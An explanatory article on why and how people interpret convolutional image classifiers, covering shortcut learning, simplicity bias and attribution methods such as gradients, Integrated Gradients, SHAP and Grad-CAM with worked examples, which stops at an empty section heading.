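# Why interpret deep convolutional networks: detecting bias, improving robustness and understanding decisions

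## What a convolutional network computes and why people want to interpret it

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a short list of numbers, one for each class it can assign, such as "waterbird" and "landbird", or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Programmers choose the general form of the computation, and an optimisation procedure uses labelled examples to set its very large number of adjustable values, called weights, so no programmer writes the rule that leads from the pixels to those numbers. "Deep" refers to the number of layers in the computation. Buhrmester, Münch and Arens (2019), in *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, estimate that one common network, VGG-19, has about 144 million weights and that another, ResNet, needs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image.

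Anyone can check any one of those operations, but people lack a description of the whole network that is both true and short enough to understand. Interpretation is the attempt to supply one. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use "interpretability" to mean how far a system's workings can be described in terms a person understands.

### From pixels to class scores

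A convolutional network might receive a colour photograph of a gull, 224 pixels high and 224 wide. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network starts from 150,528 numbers.

The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three. The network places each filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. Suppose the image is grey and every row of the filter reads −1, 0, 1. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch that is dark (0) in its left and middle columns and bright (1) in its right column, the sum is 3, and over the mirror image of that patch it is −3. This filter therefore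 detects one kind of vertical edge, and it can do so anywhere in the image because it uses the same nine weights at every position. For a colour image, the filter needs a grid for each of the three colours, or 27 weights in all. A layer typically runs dozens of filters side by side, each with its own feature map.

Every value then passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The −3 becomes 0. Without a nonlinear step like this between the layers, any stack of filters would amount to a single weighted sum of the pixels.

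Max-pooling halves the height and width of each feature map by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. This discards an edge's exact position but preserves its approximate location. The next layer's filters run over all of these smaller maps at once, so they can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner or a repeated texture. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, each value in a feature map depends on a large part of the photograph. Nothing in this procedure ensures that a deep feature map corresponds to something people have a name for, such as a beak.

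At the end, in many designs, the network averages each of the last feature maps into one number *a*ₖ and forms a weighted sum for every class *c*:

*s*_c = Σₖ *w*_ck *a*ₖ + *b*_c

This *s*_c is the class score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: *p*_c = exp(*s*_c) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ). If the gull gets a score of 3.0 for "waterbird" and 1.0 for "landbird", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of 13.0 and 11.0 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A class's probability can therefore rise just because another class's score fell, so explaining the probability of 0.88 is not quite the same as explaining the score of 3.0.

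Since about 2020, convolutional networks have competed with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence every other, instead of applying small local filters. Many large general-purpose image models now use transformers. In 2026, convolutional networks are still common where labelled images are few or hardware is limited, such as in outlining organs and tumours in medical scans, detecting objects on phones and cameras, or inspecting parts on a production line. Some systems combine both designs.

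### What training rewards and what a test set misses

Training a classifier requires a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct class. If the gull photograph is labelled "waterbird", its loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13; if it were labelled "landbird", the loss would be about 2.1. The standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of images, computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the average loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The loss is calculated only from the probabilities and the labels, so it does not measure which part of the image produced the score. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) starts from this limitation, that a single metric is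 an incomplete description of a real-world task.

Developers check that a network has not simply memorised its training images by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training. They usually choose these images at random, so both sets share the same regularities, including accidental ones. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes can appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the original data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on data of the same kind can show which rule the network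 learned. The network in this example was fully connected, without shared filters. A convolutional network could not learn this particular shortcut, as they note, but it can learn many others, such as relying on backgrounds or textures.

A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to the task. Reaching correct answers by relying on such a cue is called Clever Hans behaviour, or shortcut learning. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to its handler's unintended changes of posture and expression. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists random splits that preserve the training data's biases among the causes of the problem.

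A small calculation shows how much a test score can fail to reveal. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly every bird appears against the background you would expect. Researchers use a benchmark of this kind called Waterbirds. As *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) illustrates, the bird's class matches the background in the majority groups but not in the minority groups. The shares below are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

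| Group | Share of images | Accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 49% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 1% | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 49% | 100% |

On a test set from the same source, this classifier scores 49 + 49 = 98%. On a set with equal numbers from each group, it scores 50%, no better than chance. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue it handles worst, is 0%. Another classifier, which depends only on the bird, is right 95% of the time in every group. A developer who goes by the ordinary test score will pick the first classifier, which uses the background.

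Worst-group accuracy would have revealed the mistake, but to compute it, someone must first think of the background as a possible factor and label it in every test image. The classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images, and their connection to the background isn't apparent until someone sorts them by it.

### Simplicity bias

The loss only partly explains this. A network that uses the background alone to predict probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 lowers its average loss from 0.693, the loss from 50/50 guessing, to about 0.098. It can therefore achieve 86% of the possible reduction without any information about birds. But a rule based on the bird could, in principle, bring the loss to zero, so the loss doesn't explain why training so often stops short of that.

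Much of the answer seems to be simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to pick up the easiest predictive feature first and sometimes no others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as simpler if a decision boundary with fewer straight pieces is enough to get the best accuracy that the feature allows. They then built images by joining a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class. They trained four convolutional networks on 50,000 such images, and all four reached 100% accuracy.

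Shah and colleagues tested which half the networks used with an intervention, a deliberate change to the input to see whether the output changes. They replaced one half of each test image with the corresponding half of a randomly drawn one. The class scores stayed essentially the same when the photographs were replaced, but were completely scrambled when the digits were. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, could learn from the photographs, reaching 95.4% when trained on the car and truck photographs alone.

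In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on synthetic data in which the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex features allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway and ended at about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% once that feature was removed from the data. This result is harder to dismiss than the ones with digits and cars, because here the bias also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set. This may be partly because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, since the weights change little when the loss is already small.

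How strong does a cue have to be? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a very simple case. Each input consists of two numbers, β_c·*y* for the real feature and β_s·*a* for the cue, where the label *y* and the cue *a* are each +1 or −1 and agree with probability α. A linear model under gradient descent goes for the cue when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

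The two sides are proportional to the speeds at which the two weights start to grow from zero, so the inequality shows which weight grows faster at first. With the bird shares above, α is 0.98 and the factor 2α − 1 is 0.96, so the cue's weight grows faster if the cue is only about 4% stronger than the real feature. At α = 0.75 the cue would have to be twice as strong, and at α = 0.5, where cue and label are unrelated, no strength would be enough.

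These results don't show that simplicity bias always occurs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the evidence for its extreme form came from semi-synthetic images, because features in ordinary photographs have no rigorous definition. The paper's own proof covers networks with one hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and photographs and reports that a method based on spectral dynamics finds networks that use the photographs.

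The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe, but only once, whereas every example that a rule predicts badly adds bits to the total. In the bird example, the background rule's errors add about 0.14 bits per image. That is 140 bits for a thousand images and 140,000 bits for a million, at which point a more complicated rule about birds may reduce the total. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks did move from simple shortcuts to complex features along the path this account predicts. The account does not predict this shift when the shortcut has no exceptions, because a better rule would have no mistakes to correct. Geirhos and colleagues had already warned that enlarging a dataset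 does not by itself remove shortcut opportunities.

### Three questions under one name

People who ask for a network to be interpretable may want to know what cue it uses, what it will do when it is given different images, or why it gave a particular output for a particular image. The bird classifier shows that these are separate requests.

"It uses the background" describes the network's behaviour over many images, which is what someone looking for bias needs to know. Predicting the network's accuracy elsewhere also requires knowing something about the distribution shift, the difference between the training data and the data in use. A classifier that depends only on the background is correct when background and bird match, so its accuracy will stay at 98% at a new site where the ducks keep to the pond but fall sharply at one where they graze on the lawn. The owner of a single misclassified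 photograph needs an explanation of that case. If the network mixes several cues, an account of its usual behaviour can be right in general but wrong about that image.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and covered several distinct aims. He found papers that invoked it to support trust, causal discovery, transfer to new conditions, fairness, and useful information for human decision-makers. Not all of these aims require interpretation. If trust just means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model already warrants it. Lipton argued that the aims share a mismatch between the training objective and what matters when the model is used. Ordinary evaluation computes a score from predictions and correct labels, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something the score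 doesn't measure. He concluded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should define the term and, for explanations made after training, state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue that explanation is needed when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. They consider it unnecessary when errors have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice so well that they trust it despite its imperfections. One of their examples is sorting mail by postal code. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A 2% error rate is a known quantity that people can reason about, whereas "do not go by the scenery" is a requirement that nobody wrote into the loss. They also suggest that searching for bias requires global understanding of the patterns in a model's overall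 behaviour, while justifying a decision requires local understanding of the reasons for that output.

When a network's objective is incomplete, one alternative to interpreting the network is to complete the objective. Lipton names richer loss functions and metrics as one way forward, and Doshi-Velez and Kim grant that research on fairness and privacy flourished without any need for interpretability once those fields had formal criteria. In the bird example, anyone who suspects that the network relies on the background should label the background and measure worst-group accuracy, which is more direct than seeking an explanation. Interpretation is useful earlier, when nobody yet knows which cue to label.

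### Faithful and plausible explanations

For that job an explanation has to be true of the network, which people can't easily judge by looking. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output, from plausible ones, which convince people. An explanation can be one without being the other. They write about language models, but the distinction also applies directly to images. Suppose the bird network depends only on the background, and a tool produces an attribution map for it, an image-shaped array that scores how much each pixel or region counted towards the output. A map that highlights the gull's head and wings will satisfy most viewers, even though it is false. If the map highlights the waves instead, it looks like a malfunction of the tool, but it is faithful and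 reveals a fault in the network.

Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Lipton similarly worried that developers who tune explanations to please their audience could produce misleading ones, deliberately or not.

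Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to grade the explanation, they would not need it. Better task performance with explanations does not show that they are faithful either. In a thought experiment of theirs, a tool highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight is false as an account of the model. Despite this benefit, the tool would be useless for finding a spurious cue.

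They propose measuring faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, and asking when a method is faithful enough for its intended use. They do not require perfect faithfulness because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can always find inputs on which a method departs from what the model does.

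## How attribution maps are computed

Each method described here takes a trained network, an image *x* and a target class *c*, and returns an attribution map. Maps that look alike can measure different things, and whether a map is faithful enough for a given use depends on what it measures. Some methods measure local sensitivity, meaning how much the class score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Others take the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a baseline input, often a black image, and divide it among the pixels to measure their contributions relative to that baseline. A third approach covers part of the image and measures how far the score falls.

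### Gradients

In a linear classifier, where *s*_c = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*_c, the weight *w*ᵢ is how much the class score *s*_c rises when the input value *x*ᵢ rises by 1. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but very close to a given image, a linear function approximates it well. The weights of that function are the derivatives ∂*s*_c/∂*x*ᵢ, which together form the gradient.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into an attribution map. They ran the image through the network to get the score, then carried derivatives from the score back to the pixels by backpropagation, the layer-by-layer use of the chain rule that also serves in training. For the gull photograph, this would give 150,528 derivatives. To get one value per pixel, they kept the largest magnitude among the three colours *k*:

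*M*ᵢⱼ = maxₖ |∂*s*_c/∂*x*ᵢⱼₖ|

In the backward pass, a ReLU keeps the derivative from the layer above if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, and otherwise sets it to zero. A max-pooling step sends the derivative to the position that held the largest value. One backward pass is enough to compute the whole map.

A large value at the gull's eye means that slightly changing the pixels there would affect the score, not that the eye accounts for the gull's current score.

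Gradient maps usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations: the scattered pixels may really matter to the network, or the derivatives may fluctuate over distances too small to mean anything. To illustrate the second, they tracked the derivatives at one pixel while gradually adding noise too faint for a person to notice. The derivatives changed a great deal, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, makes *n* copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages the gradient maps:

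*M*_smooth(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *M*(*x* + *e*ᵢ), with each *e*ᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Averaging the sensitivity maps of many noisy copies of an image gives the average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of that image. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the standard deviation of the noise, σ, was 10–20% of the range of pixel values, or about 25 to 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. They had no ground truth and judged the maps by eye, so their comparison is mainly evidence that the smoothed maps look more plausible.

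The added noise pushes a black pixel below zero in half of the copies, so the network receives values that no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples. It puts the proportion as high as 12.62% and adapts the sampling to reduce it.

### Contributions relative to a baseline

In a linear classifier, the product *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is exactly what input *i* adds to the score. Gradient times input applies the same idea to a deep network by multiplying each pixel value by its derivative:

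*A*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · ∂*s*_c/∂*x*ᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives an array of positive and negative values. In a ReLU network without bias terms, these add up exactly to the class score, because doubling every pixel value doubles the score. The maps tend to look sharper than plain gradients, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

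Most networks do have biases, and then gradient times input can miss a contribution altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

This function equals *x* from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger *x*. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet the input affects the output, which would be 0 if *x* were 0. Researchers call this problem saturation, and it occurs in an image classifier when a cue is so strong that slightly more or less of it doesn't change the output. SmoothGrad hardly helps. With a σ of 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only 0.6% of the noisy samples fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

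Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the image:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

*F* is the network's output for the target class. With a black baseline, the path gradually fades the photograph in from black. In the small example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5, and Integrated Gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.

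That is the entire difference between *f*(2) and *f*(0), and the match is no accident. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

If the gull photograph scores 3.0 for "waterbird" and a black image scores 0.2, the attributions add up to 2.8.

Software approximates the integral with an average over *m* points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. The small example needs more than 20 because its slope changes abruptly at *x* = 1. If the slope there counts as zero, 20 evenly spaced points give 0.9 and 100 give 0.98.

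Any smooth path from the baseline to the image gives attributions with the same total, so completeness alone does not single out this method. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it is the simplest path and gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. They also claimed that it was the only path with this symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements. One of these requires linearity, completeness, symmetric monotonicity, and zero attribution for any input the function ignores. Such theorems establish which method follows from a set of axioms, but they can't establish that someone looking for a spurious cue needs those axioms.

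### Other rules for the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also divides up the class score, but without following a path. It takes the score as the "relevance" of the output unit, distributes it over the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and continues down to the pixels. A common version of the rule is

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ [*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / (Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ + ε)] *R*ₖ

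Here *a*ⱼ is the output of unit *j*, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight from unit *j* to unit *k* in the layer above, and ε is a small number, with the same sign as the sum, that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit receives the values 2 and 1 with weights 3 and −1, so its value is 6 − 1 = 5. If its relevance is also 5, the first input receives a relevance of 6 and the second receives −1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what ε and the biases absorb, so the values in the finished map add up to roughly the class score.

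*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a result that this version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network with no biases. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also agrees with both in that case, because the gradient is constant along the path. In other networks, LRP can depend on how the computation is arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input, and LRP assigned different attributions to the same input in each. They regard this as a defect, since training might arrive at either arrangement by chance. The objection is weaker if the aim is to describe the internal computation, which does differ between the two networks.

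Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, is the gradient computation with an extra condition at each ReLU. An ordinary backward pass blocks the derivative if the unit was inactive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if the derivative arriving from above is negative:

*R*_below = *R*_above if the unit was active and *R*_above > 0, and 0 otherwise

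*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel therefore stands out in guided backpropagation only if it has a path to the output on which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. This removes much of the clutter, but the remaining values no longer measure sensitivity, and their sum has no particular meaning. For example, the true gradient of *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 0.5 is 1. The function subtracts the ReLU's output, so the derivative that reaches the ReLU from above is −1. Guided backpropagation replaces it with 0, so *x* gets an attribution of 0. Here *x* raises the output by reducing the term that is subtracted, and the extra condition discards all evidence of that kind. Adebayo and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same when they replaced the network's trained weights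 with random ones.

### Removing parts of the image

Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In terms of the class score, the value for a region *r* is

*O*ᵣ = *s*_c(*x*) − *s*_c(*x* with *r* covered)

In one photograph, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In another, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to writing on a car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strongly active feature may therefore affect the network's output less than a weaker one.

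Occlusion is slow because the network must run again for every position of the square. A 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 169 positions on a 224-pixel image. The size of the square also affects the result, since a small one may leave enough of a cue visible to keep the score from falling. A photograph with a grey square in it is also unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall partly because the image is unfamiliar. Sundararajan and colleagues make this objection to tests that alter pixels, and it applies to occlusion too.

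LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, covers many regions at once. For images, the usual procedure first divides the photograph into perhaps 50 segments of similar colour. It then creates many versions with a random selection of segments hidden behind a plain colour, and records the class score for each. If *z*ᵢ is 1 when segment *i* is visible and 0 when it is hidden, LIME fits a linear model by choosing the coefficients β that minimise

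Σ_z π(*z*) [*s*_c(*x*_z) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢ*z*ᵢ]²

where *x*_z is the altered photograph and the weight π(*z*) is larger for versions closer to the original. The coefficient βᵢ is the attribution for the whole of segment *i*. It estimates the average effect of showing that segment while others come and go. Since the method uses only inputs and outputs, two networks with the same behaviour get the same explanation, as long as the samples are the same.

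SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are *n* segments, and *v*(*S*) is the class score when only the segments in *S* are visible:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out segment *i*. This is the same as revealing the segments in every possible order and averaging how much the score rises when segment *i* appears.

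Suppose the gull photograph has two segments, bird and water. The "waterbird" score is 0 with both hidden, 1 with only the bird visible, 2.5 with only the water visible, and 3 with both visible. The bird adds 1 if revealed first and 0.5 if revealed second, averaging 0.75. The water likewise adds 2.5 or 2, averaging 2.25. These values add up to 3, so SHAP also has completeness. Occlusion gives 0.5 for the bird and 2 for the water, which leaves 0.5 of the score unassigned because the two segments partly duplicate each other.

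With 50 segments there are over 10¹⁵ combinations, so software has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample, often by fitting LIME's linear model with a special choice of weights. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the Shapley approach for single pixels and thought it required too much computation. They also suspected that combinations of image and baseline unlike anything in training would distort the attributions. Using segments reduces the computation but doesn't remove the possible distortion, and it limits the detail of the map. If a hospital tag shares a segment with part of a shoulder, both get the same value.

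The next table shows the results of five methods on two small functions, with 0 as the baseline or replacement value. The second function, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), also comes from Sundararajan and colleagues.

| Method | What a value measures | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2 | min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Local sensitivity | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | Local sensitivity, scaled by the input value | 0 | 1 and 0 |
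| Integrated Gradients | Contribution relative to the baseline, along a straight path | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | Effect of removing one input | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | Contribution relative to the baseline, averaged over all orders | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The minimum of *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3 is 1, but the occlusion values add up to 2 because removing either input reduces the output to 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, which is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley value splits the credit because the output is 0 unless both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value here is "somewhat subjective". Two maps of the same photograph can therefore disagree even when neither contains an error.

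### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) scores positions in the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose this layer because its feature maps tend to respond to recognisable parts of objects while preserving their rough location. They also wanted maps that differ between classes. Guided backpropagation had produced nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog" in a photograph containing both animals.

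The method computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every value in the last feature maps, *A*ᵏ, and averages the derivatives for each map into a single weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and applies a ReLU:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*s*_c/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

*L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

*Z* is the number of positions in a feature map. The method is similar to gradient times input, but it uses feature maps instead of pixels and one average gradient for each map.

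Suppose there are two feature maps, [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 4]], with weights 0.5 and −0.25. The first map is active at the top left and counts in favour of the class, while the second is active at the bottom right and counts against it. The weighted sum is

0.5 × [[2, 0], [0, 0]] − 0.25 × [[0, 0], [0, 4]] = [[1, 0], [0, −1]]

and the ReLU changes this to [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. A viewer sees one bright corner and no trace of the equally strong evidence against the class in the opposite corner. In a network that averages its last feature maps and takes a weighted sum of the averages, the four values before the ReLU add up to the class score without its bias term. Here they add up to 0, so the feature maps provide no net support for the class that the map appears to confirm.

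Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative values probably belong to other objects in the image, and because their method located objects less accurately without it. Those are good reasons if the goal is to find the dog. To explain why the score was low, they offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, this variant gives [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which marks the region whose removal should raise the score.

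The grid has only 14 by 14 cells in the VGG networks they used, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. Software usually enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest cells. For example, if the grid [[1, 0], [0, 0]] is enlarged to four by four with its values kept in the corners, the top row becomes 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, and nine of the sixteen pixels are above zero. The soft outline on the photograph comes from this averaging, not from anything the network computed at that resolution. The location is also less certain than it looks, because each value in a late feature map draws on a large part of the photograph. A bright patch over the gull's wing may be partly due to the water around it.

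To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. It gets its fine lines from guided backpropagation, but also inherits that method's faults.

Earlier layers have finer grids, often 56 by 56, but class activation maps from these layers tend to be noisy and less specific to the class. RefineCAM, which Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tries to combine the advantages of both. It computes a map at an early layer *l* and at a series of deeper layers, enlarges them all to the size of the image, multiplies them pixel by pixel, and rescales the product to run from 0 to 1:

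*L*_refined = Π *L*ₘ, over the selected layers *m* ≥ *l*

Multiplying attribution maps together keeps a pixel bright only if it is bright in every map, so the method cannot restore a region that any one map lacks. Multiplication also increases contrast by itself. If one pixel has the value 0.9 in each of three maps and another has 0.6 in each, their products are 0.73 and 0.22.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and rated the maps with their own composite quality score. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the average score rose from 0.37 to 0.51 in the convolutional network ResNet18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 in the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny, but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 in Swin-Tiny, a transformer. For Guided Grad-CAM, the average score fell in all four networks. The unrefined maps came from the same early layer,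 which is known to produce poor maps, so the gains don't show that RefineCAM improves on ordinary Grad-CAM at the last layer.

The comparison also included ShapleyCAM (Cai et al., 2025), which still takes a weighted sum of feature maps but bases the weights on Shapley values. Without refinement, ShapleyCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM++ on three of the four networks, all except ConvNeXt-Tiny.

### Choices that change the picture

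After choosing a method, the user still has to choose several settings, and the baseline can change the values completely. In the example of *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 lowers the Integrated Gradients result from 1 to 0, because *f*(1) and *f*(2) are equal. In an image, any pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution because the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, a map that multiplies gradients by pixel values can never highlight the ball. With a white baseline, the map could highlight the ball but not the background.

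Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. This advice does not suit every task. On a chest X-ray, black can carry signal because it can mean air in the lungs. In a network with only two classes, the probabilities for a black image add up to 1, so they can't both be near zero. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP require a similar choice of colour to replace a hidden region.

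The target class matters just as much, and a map for a class doesn't prove that the network predicted that class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, was about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog.

Whoever makes the map also has to decide between the class score and the probability. For the two bird classes, the gradient of the probability is

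∂*p*_water/∂*x* = *p*_water (1 − *p*_water) (∂*s*_water/∂*x* − ∂*s*_land/∂*x*)

Because of the last term, the map also includes pixels that only lower the "landbird" score. The factor in front makes all the values smaller as the network becomes more certain. It is about 0.1 at the gull's probability of 0.88, but only 0.0001 at 0.9999.

Many attribution maps show absolute values, which makes evidence for and against the class look the same. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, where the sign often depends on lighting: a white ball on a dark background has positive gradients, while a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones. The sign is informative for MNIST's handwritten digits, which are always white on black. It was also informative when Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye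 disease. They showed positive values in green and negative values in red. The edges of the lesions were positive and the interiors negative, a difference that absolute values would have hidden. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

The last step is to map the values to colours. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the largest value, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 500 or so pixels of a 224 × 224 pixel image the same colour. Most software then stretches each map to fill the whole colour range. This discards the total that completeness guarantees, and it hides differences in scale between maps. A map for "waterbird" can look as strong as one for "landbird" even if its values are a hundred times smaller.

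## Finding spurious cues in trained networks

Worst-group accuracy reveals a spurious cue only if someone has already thought of the cue and labelled it. Other cues, such as a line of text in the corner of some images, can go unnoticed. Researchers search for them by looking at attribution maps one at a time, by sorting many maps into groups, or by examining the features the network has learned. These methods only suggest that the network relies on a cue. Confirming this requires an intervention, or images in which the cue appears without the class.

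### Looking at maps one at a time

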